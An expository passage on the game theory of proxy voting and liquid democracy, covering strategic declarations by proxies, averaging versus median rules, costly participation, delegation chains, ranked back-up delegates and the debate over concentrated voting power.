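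Proxies who also learn who is winning have more information to use when deciding whether to lie. A lie is safe if it cannot make the outcome worse for the proxy in any situation that fits what the proxy knows, and makes it better in at least one. Bielous and Meir first studied safe lies by proxies who have no vote of their own, so their declarations cannot move the median. With these lies, the outcome never moves farther from the true median, but it may stop before reaching it.

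An example from the 2023 version shows how this can happen when proxies do vote. Two proxies are at −30 and 90, and three followers are at −50, 0 and 10. The true median is 0, but if both proxies report truthfully, the outcome is −30, with a social cost of 210.

1. Since −30 beats 90, everyone can infer that the true median is below 30, halfway between them. The proxy at 90 declares 29 and wins.
2. Everyone now knows that the median is above −0.5, halfway between −30 and 29. The proxy at −30 declares 25, which is a safe improvement on 29, and wins.
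3. The median could still be anywhere up to 27. If it were just below 27, any move to the left by the proxy at 25 would let 29 win, so this proxy has no safe move. The other proxy can move closer to 25 but cannot change the outcome.

The outcome stays at 25, which is slightly closer to the true median than −30 was, but the social cost has risen to 235. If the proxy at −30 had known that the median was 0, they could have found a better position on the left.

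The process ends badly because the proxy at −30 makes a large concession. Bielous and Meir show that proxies avoid this mistake if they minimise their maximum regret. Regret is the difference between the outcome a proxy gets and the best outcome the proxy could have got if they had known the median. The proxy finds the largest regret that each possible declaration might cause, then chooses the declaration with the smallest maximum.

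After the proxy at 90 has declared 29, this method leads the proxy at −30 to declare −0.5, the lowest possible value of the median. There are two ways to regret this choice:

- If the median is just above −0.5, a declaration close to −30 would have won, so the proxy has conceded about 29.5 too much.
- If the median is just above 14.25, declaring −0.5 narrowly loses and the outcome stays at 29. A slightly higher declaration would have won, so the regret is again about 29.5.

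A lower declaration would increase the second regret, and a higher one would increase the first. In this example, declaring −0.5 wins and gives a social cost of 180.5, just above the minimum of 180.

In general, a losing proxy who minimises maximum regret declares the end of the median's possible range nearest their own side, and so never crosses the median. Bielous and Meir conclude that the outcome then converges to the true median, again provided that the steps do not shrink too fast. But the method ignores how likely each possible median is, and a proxy with a good opinion poll would have little reason to weigh an improbable median as heavily as a probable one.

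Convergence also depends on repeated counts, each of which gives the proxies new information. Duggan and Fey note that in models of a single election, candidates who care about policy no longer choose the same position once they are uncertain how people will vote. Suppose two proxies whose true positions are −1 and 1 believe that the median of a large electorate is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3. If each proxy's loss is their distance from the outcome, they declare −0.3 and 0.3 in equilibrium. If the left proxy moved in to −0.2, their chance of winning would rise from 50% to 58%, but the average outcome would move from 0 to about 0.008, slightly farther from −1. Moving out to −0.4 would also move the average outcome to about 0.008.

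Minimising maximum regret would give the same positions for that range. In Bielous and Meir's model, announcing each winner can narrow the range and bring the proxies closer together, but in a single election they stay 0.6 apart.

### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

Under averaging, proxies often gain by declaring a position more extreme than their own. Bielous and Meir leave averaging to future work, so the following calculation for the union is an illustration rather than a published result. The proxies are at 1, 5 and 9, and the followers are at 2, 4, 6 and 8. For now, the scale has no upper limit.

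| Declaration by the proxy at 9 | Weight of this proxy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 3 | 4.67 |
| 9 (truthful) | 2 | 5 |
| 10.9 | 2 | 5.54 |
| 12 | 1 | 4.86 |
| 41 | 1 | 9 |

Declaring 10.9 moves two votes farther up the scale and loses no followers. Declaring 12 loses the follower at 8, who is now closer to the proxy at 5, so the outcome falls below its value under a truthful declaration. Moderating to 6.9 attracts the follower at 6 but also lowers the outcome, because the proxy's votes now count at a much lower position.

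The last row shows why an averaging rule needs limits on what people can declare. The proxy at 9 always keeps their own vote, so they can get exactly the outcome they want by declaring a high enough position. If the scale ends at 10, as it does in the union, their best declaration is 10, which gives an outcome of 5.29. The proxy at 1 can respond by declaring 0, which returns the outcome to 5. Both proxies have then exaggerated without gaining, and neither can gain by changing their declaration while the other's stays the same.

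*A spatial model of political competition and proportional representation* (Ortuño-Ortín, 1997) shows the same pattern with two parties. The parties care about policy and declare positions between 0 and 1. Each voter supports the nearer party, and the averaging rule sets the policy. In the main example, voters are most numerous at 0.5 and become steadily rarer towards both ends. The parties declare 1/4 and 3/4 even if their favourite policies are closer to the centre, but the outcome is 0.5, the median.

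A party that moves outwards places its existing votes at a more extreme position but loses some voters to its rival. Suppose the left party at L moves left by a small distance d, while the right party stays at R. If F is the left party's share of the vote, the first effect lowers the outcome by F × d. The midpoint between the parties moves left by d/2, so if f is the density of voters there, a share f × d/2 of the electorate switches to the right party. This raises the outcome by f × (d/2) × (R − L). The two effects balance when

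R − L = 2F / f.

In equilibrium each party has half the vote, so the distance between them is 1/f, where f is the density of voters at the median. In the main example f is 2, so the parties are 1/2 apart. If voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, f is 1 and the parties go to opposite ends of the scale.

These equilibrium positions depend on where the voters are, not on the parties' exact preferences. In the main example, a left party whose favourite policy was 0.1 would also declare 1/4, understating how far left it is. Averaging encourages proxies to exaggerate only if their true positions are more moderate than the equilibrium ones.

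Matakos, Troumpounis and Xefteris (2013), in *Electoral Rule Disproportionality and Platform Polarization*, connect averaging to rules that favour the largest party. They assume that the ratio of the two parties' seats equals the ratio of their votes raised to a power n, and that the policy is the average of the parties' positions weighted by seats. If n is 1, seats are proportional to votes. As n grows, the winner takes nearly all the seats, which for two proxies approaches the median rule.

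In their example, voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the parties start at the two ends. If the left party moves from 0 to 0.2, it wins 60% of the vote. With n = 1, the outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.52, so the move hurts the party. With n = 3, 60% of the vote brings 77% of the seats and the outcome falls to 0.38, so the move helps the party. Extending the balance above to this rule divides the equilibrium distance between the parties by n, so with n = 3 they would declare positions of 1/3 and 2/3.

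Matakos and colleagues also report election data showing that parties' positions are closer together where the electoral rule favours the winner more. Merrill and Adams (2007), in *The effects of alternative power-sharing arrangements*, find a similar contrast in a model with several parties. When parties share power, they declare positions about as extreme as under single-party rule, or more so, but the resulting policies are more moderate.

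All these calculations assume that followers choose the nearest proxy, which limits how far a proxy can exaggerate. The limit is weaker when followers are strategic. When the proxy at 9 in the union declares 12, a follower at 8 who cares about the outcome has no reason to leave, because switching to the proxy at 5 would lower the outcome from 5.86 to 4.86.

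## The choice between voting and delegating when voting takes effort

In the results so far, nobody chooses whether to vote or delegate. But a union member who expects their vote not to change the decision has little reason to spend an evening at a meeting. Cohensius and colleagues study this choice in a participation game. A limited number of people, who all know each other's true positions, can either vote or stay inactive. Those who stay inactive delegate to the voter whose position is nearest their own, as does the rest of a very large population. Nobody can declare a false position. People vote only if this brings the outcome closer to their own position, and if their vote would change nothing, they prefer to save the effort.

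### Who still votes

Suppose the union has thousands of members, spread evenly from 0 to 10, and only those at 1, 3, 6 and 7 are available to vote. The true median is 5.

| Rule | Outcome if all four vote | Who votes in equilibrium | Equilibrium outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, no delegation | 3 | The member at 1 | 1 |
| Median, with delegation | 6 | The member at 6 | 6 |
| Averaging, no delegation | 4.25 | All four | 4.25 |
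| Averaging, with delegation | 4.6 | The members at 1 and 7 | 4.6 |

Under the median rule without delegation, voters drop out until only one is left. Cohensius and colleagues assume that ties go to the lower outcome, so with an even number of voters, anyone above the outcome can leave without changing it, and with an odd number, anyone below it can. The tie-breaking rule decides who wins, because if the last voter is not the lowest member, the lowest member can vote and win the tie between the two.

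With delegation, participation falls just as far, but the only person who votes is the one nearest the true median. That person wins whoever else votes, so the others can abstain. Cohensius and colleagues proved that this is the only equilibrium for any population. They found the same pattern for votes on a very large number of yes/no issues, where usually only the most conformist person votes.

Free-riding is harmless here because voting takes very little effort. If only the members at 6 and 7 are available and the one at 7 is already voting, the member at 6 can lower the outcome by just one step. If voting took more effort than that step was worth, the member at 6 would not vote and the outcome would remain 7.

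Under averaging with delegation, the two most extreme members always vote. If the member at 3 also voted, 20% of the population would switch their delegation from the member at 1, raising the average by 0.4, and 10% would switch from the member at 7, lowering it by 0.4. The member at 3 therefore has no reason to vote, but the effects cancel only because members are spread evenly. If views cluster around a single peak, there can be an equilibrium in which everyone available votes. If views cluster at both ends, at most four people vote, two on each side of the outcome.

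### How accuracy improves with more people

Delegation selects the person nearest the true median. In a random pool of n people, that person is typically about 1/n away from it, so the squared error falls as 1/n². The median of the pool is farther away, at about 1/√n.

The following figures for a population spread evenly from −1 to 1 come from standard formulas for random samples.

| People available | No delegation, all vote | No delegation, people vote only if it matters | With delegation |
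|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.077 | 0.72 | 0.013 |
| 101 | 0.0097 | 0.96 | 0.00019 |

The last column depends on how many people could have voted, and is the same whether all of them vote or only one does. Without delegation, a larger pool of available voters makes strategic participation worse, because the lowest member of the pool is closer to the bottom of the scale.

Cohensius and colleagues proved that with delegation the squared error stays below 4/n² for this population, and below 7/n² for single-peaked populations on the same scale. In their simulations, which used 1,000 random samples for each pool size, the error fell at the same rate in lopsided populations, for which they have no proof.

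Delegation also makes averaging much more accurate when the population is spread evenly. If the lowest available person is a distance a from the bottom of this scale and the highest is b from the top, the outcome misses the centre by (a² − b²)/4. With people at −0.9 and 0.8, the error is 0.0075.

These rates hold only if the pool of people willing to attend is random. If only people with strong views are willing, even a large pool may contain nobody near the median.

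### One voter's choice

In the participation game, people know what they want. Bloembergen, Grossi and Lackner (2018), in *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy*, study voters who have to work it out. There are two options, and one of them is better for each voter, but the voter may misjudge which. Voter i votes for the right one with probability qᵢ, the voter's accuracy, which is at least one half. Reaching this accuracy takes effort eᵢ, so voting is worth

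qᵢ − eᵢ.

Delegating takes no effort. If pᵢⱼ is the chance that the same option is better for voter i and contact j, delegating to j is worth

qⱼpᵢⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)(1 − pᵢⱼ).

The second term covers a contact who needs the opposite option from the voter but mistakenly votes for the one the voter needs.

Suppose a voter has an accuracy of 0.85, at an effort of 0.10, and two contacts who will both vote.

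| Choice | Accuracy of the person voting | Chance that they need the same option | Chance that the vote is right for the voter | Value after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Delegate to the expert | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Delegate to the like-minded contact | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The voter delegates to the like-minded contact, even though this contact is the least accurate of the three. The voter would vote instead if the effort of voting were below 0.08.

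These voters want their own vote to be right, whether or not it changes the decision, but their choices still depend on each other. Suppose two friends who need the same option each have an accuracy of 0.8 and an effort of 0.1. Each gets 0.7 by voting, or 0.8 by delegating to the other, if the other votes. If both delegate to each other, no vote is cast and each gets 0.5 in the model, the value of a coin toss.

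Bloembergen and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists when it is certain which voters need the same option, and also when voting takes no effort and voters' needs are statistically independent. The proof for the second case starts with everyone voting and lets people switch one at a time to something better. No switch makes anyone else worse off, so the process must end. This argument fails when voting takes effort, because a person who stops voting to save effort may lower the accuracy of everyone who relied on them. Bloembergen and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium always exists in their general model. According to work by Escoffier and colleagues, cited in *Vote Delegation with Unknown Preferences* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Schneider, 2021), broader delegation games may have no equilibrium.

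### Free-riding and lost judgements

Delegation means that not everyone has to study the same question, but it can also leave nobody willing to study it. Bloembergen and colleagues give an example with 101 people for whom the same option is right. One person has an accuracy of 0.52 at no effort and cannot delegate. The other 100 could each be certain of the right answer at an effort of 0.49, which would leave them with 0.51. They all do slightly better by delegating to the first person, so the average accuracy is 0.52. If just one of them did the work, the other 99 could delegate to that person and the average would be above 0.99. But nobody does the work, because whoever did would end up with 0.51 instead of 0.52.

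Free-riding was much less damaging in their simulations. They placed 250 people who all needed the same option in four kinds of social network, with an average of 4 to 24 contacts each, and ran 2,500 simulations per setting. Individual accuracy averaged 0.75 and effort averaged 0.025. People could revise their choices in turn, and delegated votes could be passed on. The process always ended with a single final voter, whose accuracy was within 1% of the best in the group. With 24 contacts each, the average accuracy after delegation was 0.889, compared with 0.891 for the most accurate person.

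Each vote became more accurate, but the group's decision became less reliable. One person casting all the votes is wrong about 11% of the time, while a majority of all 250 people voting independently with an accuracy of 0.75 would almost never be wrong. When people instead chose only once, all at the same time, whether to vote or delegate, and voting took no effort, having more contacts raised the average accuracy but lowered the chance of a correct majority. When voting took effort, up to half of the people ended up in cycles of delegation, and their votes were lost.

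Later models of liquid democracy return to this problem. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) notes that concentrating votes can raise apparent competence while making the weighted majority less reliable. In its model, people delegate before a public signal arrives, and the final voters vote after it.

### Abstaining instead of delegating

A person who knows nothing about the question can also abstain, and Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1996 that this may be rational even if voting takes no effort. *A Spatial Model of Common-value Elections* (McMurray, 2011) explains that when other people vote on real information, the better option is more likely to be one vote ahead than one vote behind. An uninformed vote is therefore more likely to change the result when it goes to the worse option.

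Suppose three informed voters are each independently right 80% of the time, and a coin toss settles ties. A fourth person who knows nothing can affect the decision as follows.

| Choice of the fourth person | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|
| Vote by guessing | 82.4% |
| Delegate to one of the three | 84.8% |
| Abstain | 89.6% |

Delegating is better than guessing, but it gives one of three equally good judgements twice the weight of the others. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes more generally that a transfer of votes usually changes the relative weights of the other voters, so the delegator needs to know something about them to judge whether the transfer helps. Abstaining leaves those weights unchanged.

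If one voter is clearly better informed, some delegation can beat both abstention and universal voting. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time and four other people are each right 65% of the time.

| Number who delegate to the expert | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81.1% |
| 1 | 82.1% |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 80.0% |

If one person delegates to the expert, the expert has two votes out of five, which suits the expert's greater accuracy. If a second person delegates, the expert has a majority and the other votes no longer affect the decision. If three or four people delegate, none of them can improve the decision by being the only one to take their vote back, so the group can be stuck in an equilibrium that is worse than having everyone vote.

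In *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*, Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues (2023) study elections in which some voters want the objectively better option to win, while partisans always support their own side. They prove that the best equilibrium with delegation is at least as good as the best one without it, even when voters don't know who is a partisan. But delegation adds bad equilibria, including some in which too many people delegate to a few. Voters find the good equilibrium more easily if at least one of them is well enough informed and everyone knows who it is. Participants in the experiments in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (2022) delegated more often than they abstained.

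Dhillon and colleagues also describe a model by Armstrong and Larson in which voting takes effort but delegation never makes the group less accurate. Its voters share a goal, see every delegation already made, and stop delegating when no further delegation would help the group. But in Bloembergen and colleagues' example, each person weighs only their own accuracy and effort. Armstrong and Larson tested their model with machine-learning classifiers as voters and found no significant gain in small electorates, even from the best possible delegations.

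### Delegating to strangers

All these comparisons assume that delegators know something about the people they choose. In *Vote Delegation with Unknown Preferences*, they know nothing, so each delegated vote goes to a random voter. Gersbach and colleagues prove that, if voters' preferences are independent, the more popular option is always less likely to win with this kind of delegation than with abstention. The effect is small in their examples. With 20 voters on average, each with a 60% chance of supporting option A, A wins 81.4% of the time if everyone else abstains, 79.1% if ten others delegate, and 80.9% if 300 do. The drop is smaller with 300 delegators because random votes spread more evenly among the voters when there are many of them.

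The danger is greater when voting takes effort and a determined minority always votes. *Vote Delegation and Misbehavior* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Schneider, 2021) is motivated by blockchains, where some participants may want to disrupt the system. In one example, the majority has 30 members on average, and for each of them the effort of voting offsets 14% of the value of winning. Majority members either vote or delegate to a random voter, who may be an opponent. The table compares this with a system in which they either vote or abstain. Where there are two equilibria in which some majority members vote, the table shows the one better for the majority.

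| Number of opponents | Chance that the majority wins without delegation | With delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 84% |
| 2 | 74% | 76% |
| 3 | 74% | 71% |
| 5 | 63% | 57% |
| 6 | 61% | 0% |
| 8 | 45% | 0% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% |

With six or more opponents, voting isn't worth the cost to any member of the majority when they can delegate. They all delegate, and the opponents cast every vote. Gersbach and colleagues conclude that delegation helps when there are few opponents, but this means only one or two in the better equilibrium and up to five in the worse one, where the majority's chance of winning never exceeds 21%. They describe random delegation as a worst case, and followers who know the proxies' positions face less risk.

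Making voting easier does not always help the majority, even without delegation. Gersbach, Schichl and Tejada (2025) find in *No Midcost Democracy* that the majority's option is sure to win if voting takes negligible or high effort, but not if the effort is in between. When the effort is high, only people who always vote take part, and most of them support the majority's option. When it is intermediate, in some equilibria enough of the majority's other supporters stay at home that both options are equally likely to win.

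*The Cost Perspective of Liquid Democracy* (2025) assigns each voter one level of effort for voting and another for delegating, and examines which people should vote. In an example with six people, the arrangement that takes the least effort has one person cast all six votes, so minimising effort can conflict with keeping power dispersed.

### Fund investors and the manager's effort

The models above take a proxy's knowledge as given or assume that the proxy considers only their own vote. But a proxy with many followers may have more reason to study the question. *Voting Choice* (Malenko and Malenko, 2025) examines this incentive in investment funds. Fund managers traditionally voted all of their investors' shares, but in 2021 the asset manager BlackRock began letting some investors cast their own votes.

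In the model, a proposal raises or lowers the value of each share by 1 with equal probability. The manager's information about which is right with probability p. Investor i also has a personal reason to favour or oppose the proposal, worth xᵢ if it passes. Investors have no information of their own at first, and each delegates if

|xᵢ| ≤ 2p − 1.

If the manager is right 80% of the time, the limit is 0.6. When the other votes are tied, an investor with xᵢ = 0.5 gains 0.5 on average by always voting yes. Delegating gives (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55, because the manager votes yes half of the time, so this investor delegates. An investor with xᵢ = 0.7 chooses to vote.

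Each investor ignores two effects that delegating has on the others. It makes the decision better informed, which benefits everyone, so investors may delegate too little. But a single delegation matters only if the other votes are tied. Since the manager casts a whole block of votes on one side, a tie means that most of the investors who vote directly are on the other side. Another vote for the manager's side harms this larger group, so investors may also delegate too much. Malenko and Malenko find that delegation can be too low when many moderate investors acquire strong views, and too high when investors who were already extreme become more extreme.

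If investors instead want the same thing and differ only in their information, the equilibrium amount of delegation is the best possible. This is no longer true when information takes effort to gather. Suppose the manager receives a fraction f of the investors' gains. If everyone delegates, the manager improves p until the cost per share of a further improvement equals f times its benefit per share. If f is 1%, the manager stops when further research costs more than a hundredth of what it is worth to investors. When fewer votes are delegated, the manager's research affects the outcome less, so the manager does less of it, which gives investors another reason to vote themselves.

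Two equilibria therefore always exist. In one, everyone delegates and the manager does research. In the other, nobody delegates, the manager learns nothing, and investors rely on their own research. The second can be better if research takes investors little effort, because their separate mistakes partly cancel out. If it takes a lot of effort, they would all be better off if everyone delegated, but one investor delegating alone can't restore the manager's incentive to do research.

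## Chains of delegation in liquid democracy

In liquid democracy, proxies can pass on the votes they receive, so a follower chooses only the first link in a chain. The final voter, at the end of the chain, casts the votes. The follower cares who the final voter is, but that depends on other people's choices.

Suppose four members of the union use the median rule and take the lower of the two middle votes. D is at 0, A at 4, B at 7 and C at 9. To avoid the effort of voting, A would accept an outcome up to three steps away. B is nearest to A, at exactly three steps, so A delegates to B. But B delegates to C, who is two steps from B.

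| A's choice | B's choice | The four votes in order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate to B | Vote | 0, 7, 7, 9 | 7 |
| Delegate to B | Delegate to C | 0, 9, 9, 9 | 9 |
| Vote | Delegate to C | 0, 4, 9, 9 | 4 |

Each link is short, but A's vote ends up with someone five steps away. If A had known this, they would have voted directly. B may not have expected this either, because if A votes, the outcome is 4 whatever B does.

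*The Convergence of Iterative Delegations in Liquid Democracy in a Social Network* (Escoffier, Gilbert and Pass-Lanneau, 2019) gives a more extreme example. If everyone on a political scale delegates to their nearest neighbour on the right, the person farthest to the right casts every vote, including those of the far left.

Under the median rule, a follower with symmetric preferences still does best if their vote reaches the nearest final voter. But the follower can choose only the first delegate in the chain, and the best choice depends on how everyone else delegates. Followers therefore need to predict other people's delegations, which Bielous and Meir's theorem shows is unnecessary when each vote can be delegated only once.

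On some platforms, delegation is only a default, which followers can suspend by voting directly on an issue. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (2026) describes a model of this kind, close to LiquidFeedback, an online platform for group decisions. The option to vote directly protects A only if A checks where their vote is going before the count, which takes some of the effort that delegation was meant to save.

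### Lost votes and back-up delegates

Some chains never reach a final voter. If A delegates to B, B to C and C back to A, nobody casts their three votes or those of anyone who delegated to them. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) notes that a delegate who abstains can also void every vote in a chain. If voting directly suspends a voter's delegation, one member of the cycle can vote and have all three votes counted.

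Another repair is to let voters rank several delegates, so that a vote can go to a back-up if the first choice leads nowhere. The platform then needs a rule for choosing between chains. Kotsialou and Riley (2018), in *Incentivising Participation in Liquid Democracy with Breadth-First Delegation*, compare two:

- Depth-first search tries every chain that starts with a voter's first choice before it turns to the second choice.
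- Breadth-first search takes the shortest chain to a final voter and uses the rankings only to choose between chains of equal length.

Suppose P ranks Q first and R second as proxies, while Q ranks T first and S second. R and S vote, and T abstains. Depth-first search passes P's vote through Q to S, while breadth-first search gives it to R, whom P named. Kotsialou and Riley ask why Q's second choice should take precedence over P's own second choice.

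Breadth-first search has a drawback too, since it can skip a voter's first choice even when that delegate would have led to a final voter. *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* (2021) compares a range of rules and finds a general trade-off between keeping chains short and following voters' top choices.

### When receiving a vote does harm

When voters can rank back-up proxies, receiving a vote can harm a proxy. In Kotsialou and Riley's example, R votes yes and S votes no. T then decides to take part, ranking P first and R second. The table shows who casts each follower's vote.

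| | Depth-first, T abstains | Depth-first, T delegates | Breadth-first, T abstains | Breadth-first, T delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P's vote | S | R | R | R |
| Q's vote | S | R | S | S |
| T's vote | none | S | none | R |
| Yes votes | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| No votes | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under depth-first search, S gains T's vote, which counts as a "no", but loses those of P and Q. As a result, "no" loses 3–2, although it would have won 3–1 if T had not taken part.

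This happens because the first choices of P, Q and T form a cycle. Each search follows the cycle until it reaches someone already in the chain, then uses the back-up of the last person added. While T abstained, the searches from P and Q both ended with Q's back-up, S. Once T joins, the search from P ends with T's back-up and the search from Q ends with P's back-up, both of which are R.

Kotsialou and Riley proved that a final voter never loses by receiving a vote under breadth-first search, as long as the voting rule never leaves people worse off for voting. The same is true of depth-first search if there are no cycles. In these cases, when someone starts delegating, everyone whose chain passes through that person has the same final voter as they do, so only that final voter gains votes. Final voters are also safe in systems without back-up delegates, for the same reason.

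Behrens and Swierczek (2015), in *Preferential Delegation and the Problem of Negative Voting Weight*, had already described a similar failure. Negative voting weight occurs when a winning proposal loses because someone who had abstained delegates to a person whose vote supports it. They proved that no system with freely chosen, ranked delegates can meet all seven of these conditions:

- **Precedence:** if a voter's delegates do not delegate further, the vote follows the first choice, or the back-up if the first choice abstains.
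- **Anonymity:** people who behave in the same way are interchangeable.
- **Neutrality:** exchanging all yes and no votes exchanges the totals.
- **Consistency:** groups with no delegations between them do not affect each other.
- **Directionality:** delegating to someone does not change how that person's vote is used, unless a chain leads back to the delegator.
- **Equality:** copying a delegate's vote by hand has the same effect on the totals as delegating.
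- **No negative voting weight.**

The last step of the proof involves 13 people. Eight of them form a ring in which each person's first choice of delegate is the next member. Every second member also has a back-up outside the ring, and the four back-ups vote yes, no, no and yes, in that order. The thirteenth person votes no.

At first, one member of the ring abstains. The other conditions then require the remaining seven votes to go to a back-up who votes yes, so yes wins by nine votes to three. The abstainer then closes the ring by delegating to the next member, whose vote counts as yes. Swapping the back-ups' yes and no votes would produce the same ring turned halfway round, so the ring and its back-ups must give each side the same total, and the thirteenth vote, a no, defeats the proposal.

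Breadth-first search avoids negative voting weight, so it must break another condition, and one it breaks is equality. Suppose X ranks Y first and Z second, Y delegates to W, and both W and Z vote. Breadth-first search gives X's vote to Z, because that chain is shorter. If Y instead votes directly and copies W's vote, X's vote goes to Y. Y can therefore help W's side by voting directly rather than delegating.

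The Liquid Democracy Journal's *Readers Asked LiquidFeedback Developers Answer* points out that systems that forbid proxies to pass votes on also violate equality. In the union, the ban would stop B from passing A's vote to C, but B could copy C's vote by hand and the outcome would still be 9.

### Games over final voters

People may also keep changing their delegations once they see who represents them. Escoffier and colleagues model this as a game in which each voter ranks everyone who could end up casting their vote, along with voting themselves and abstaining. As in Alger's argument, voters care about who represents them and not about the group's decision.

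Some of these games have no equilibrium. Suppose three voters all prefer voting to abstaining. Voter 1 would accept voter 2 as a final voter but would rather vote than be represented by voter 3. Voter 2 would accept only voter 3, and voter 3 would accept only voter 1.

- If two or three of them vote, at least one accepts another who is voting and will delegate.
- If only one votes, one of the other two does not accept that person and will vote instead.
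- If nobody votes, any of them would rather vote.

When anyone can delegate to anyone, no final voter in an equilibrium accepts another as a representative, and everyone else who would rather vote than abstain accepts at least one final voter. Escoffier and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of voters meeting these conditions exists is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast for every large group. The problem remains NP-complete if people can delegate only to their contacts in a social network and nobody has more than five contacts. An equilibrium is guaranteed for all possible preferences only if the network is a tree, with no loops.

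*Iterative Delegations in Liquid Democracy with Restricted Preferences* (Escoffier, Gilbert and Pass-Lanneau, 2018) shows that when anyone may delegate to anyone, single-peaked preferences guarantee an equilibrium. Preferences are single-peaked here if the voters can be ordered along a line so that each voter, on either side of their own position, prefers a closer final voter to a more distant one.

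However, voters may never reach the equilibrium. Suppose voters 1 to 4 stand in order from left to right. Voter 1 accepts only voter 2, and voter 4 accepts only voter 3. Voter 2 likes 3 best and then 4, but rejects 1. Voter 3 likes 2 best and then 1, but rejects 4. In equilibrium, 1 and 4 vote, 2 delegates to 4, and 3 delegates to 1. But if everyone starts by voting and then takes turns making their best available choice in the order 4, 3, 1, 2, their choices repeat in a cycle from the second round on.

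| End of round | Who votes | Delegations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 to 2, 3 to 2, 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 1, 3 and 4 | 2 to 3 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 4 to 3, 3 to 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 to 2, 3 to 2, 2 to 4 |

An equilibrium exists when preferences are based on distance. Suppose each voter has a limit and accepts anyone within that distance as a final voter. Among those who would rather vote than abstain, the person with the smallest limit votes. Everyone who accepts that person is set aside, and the process repeats with those who remain. Anyone chosen later does not accept the first person, so the distance between the two exceeds the later person's limit. The first person's limit is no larger, so the first person does not accept the later one either. The same argument applies at every later step, so no one chosen to vote accepts another chosen voter.

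Escoffier and colleagues also proved that voters with distance-based preferences eventually settle if they always make their best available choice. If acceptance is always mutual, as it is when everyone has the same limit, this takes at most three rounds. Voters who accept any improvement, rather than the best one, may cycle through the same choices forever.

With distance-based preferences, where each person accepts only those within some distance limit, a beginner with a wide limit can accept an expert whose narrower limit rules out the beginner. But there can be no ring in which each person accepts the next but not the previous one. Each person would have to be closer to the next than to the previous, and distances cannot keep shrinking all the way around a ring.

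In the union example, suppose A, B, C and D each accept anyone within three steps. There are two equilibria. In one, B delegates to C while A, C and D vote, and the median outcome is 4. In the other, A and C delegate to B while B and D vote, and the outcome is 7. The order in which people choose determines which equilibrium they reach.

### The dispute over concentrated power

Chains can also give a few voters control of many votes. Researchers disagree about whether this makes decisions worse, in a dispute that began with *Liquid Democracy* (Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, 2021). In its model, one of two options is correct and each voter has a fixed chance of choosing it. Voters know only their neighbours in a network and delegate only to those who are better informed by some minimum margin, which rules out cycles.

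Delegation can do harm even under these favourable assumptions. In one example, a person who is right 80% of the time is everyone else's only neighbour, and the others are each right two thirds of the time. If everyone delegates to that person, the group is right 80% of the time, whereas if 101 people vote directly, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time.

Kahng and colleagues asked whether a better rule for delegating could avoid such losses. They considered local rules, under which each voter's choice depends only on who their neighbours are and which of them are better informed. They set two requirements:

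- **Do no harm:** any loss of accuracy compared with direct voting disappears as the group grows, in every network.
- **Positive gain:** for every large enough group size, there is some network in which delegation improves accuracy by at least a fixed amount.

They proved that no local rule meets both. A rule with positive gain must sometimes make a voter delegate, say when k of the voter's m neighbours are better informed. The proof builds a large network in which many voters are in exactly this situation and share the same k better-informed neighbours. Those k people collect so many votes that the group is almost certain to be wrong if all of them are wrong. If each is right with probability p, the chance of this is

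(1 − p)ᵏ,

however large the group is. The proof adds enough independent voters to make direct voting almost certain to succeed. The loss can be small. With three popular people who are each right 80% of the time, it is 0.8%, but it never disappears.

A central authority can avoid the problem by capping the number of votes anyone holds. Kahng and colleagues designed a procedure, Greedy Cap, that meets both requirements as long as nobody's chance of being right is too close to 0 or 1. In their proof, the cap must grow with the number of voters n, but more slowly than the square root of log n. That square root is only about 3.7 for a million voters, although the theorem limits how fast the cap grows, not its size for a particular group. Greedy Cap also moves each vote only once, so it does not allow chains of delegation.

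Procaccia then joined five other researchers in a reply. Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, argue that the negative result depends on unrealistic assumptions. In their model, anyone may delegate to anyone, and chance determines who does. They count every vote caught in a cycle as wrong, which biases the model against delegation. Delegation still meets versions of both requirements with high probability if

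- the largest weight becomes a negligible share of the votes as the group grows, and
- delegation raises the expected number of correct votes by at least a fixed fraction of the group's size.

They proved that three patterns of behaviour satisfy these conditions. In the first, everyone is equally likely to delegate and picks a better-informed person at random. In the second, less competent people delegate more often but choose anyone at random. In the third, everyone is equally likely to delegate, and more competent people are more likely to be chosen. In the second and third patterns, the largest weight grows no faster than the logarithm of the group's size. In *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2025) report that delegation in their experiments fits these two patterns.

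However, "sufficiently large" can mean very large. In the first pattern, if each person delegates with probability p, the best-informed person in a group of n has an expected weight slightly above n to the power p. The formula behind this estimate gives the following figures.

| Chance that a person delegates | Expected weight among 10,000 voters | Expected weight among 1,000,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
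| 50% | 113 (1.1%) | 1,128 (0.1%) |
| 90% | 4,139 (41%) | 261,000 (26%) |

The share shrinks as the group grows, but if 90% of people delegate, one person can still expect to hold about a quarter of a million votes.

The two sides' theorems are compatible. Kahng and colleagues require a rule to work in every network, including those where many people know the same few experts. The reply concerns typical results when anyone can delegate to anyone else and only competence affects whom they choose, so it leaves out fame unrelated to competence. Its guarantees apply best where people know of many possible delegates and spread their votes among them, which members of the German Pirate Party did not always do.

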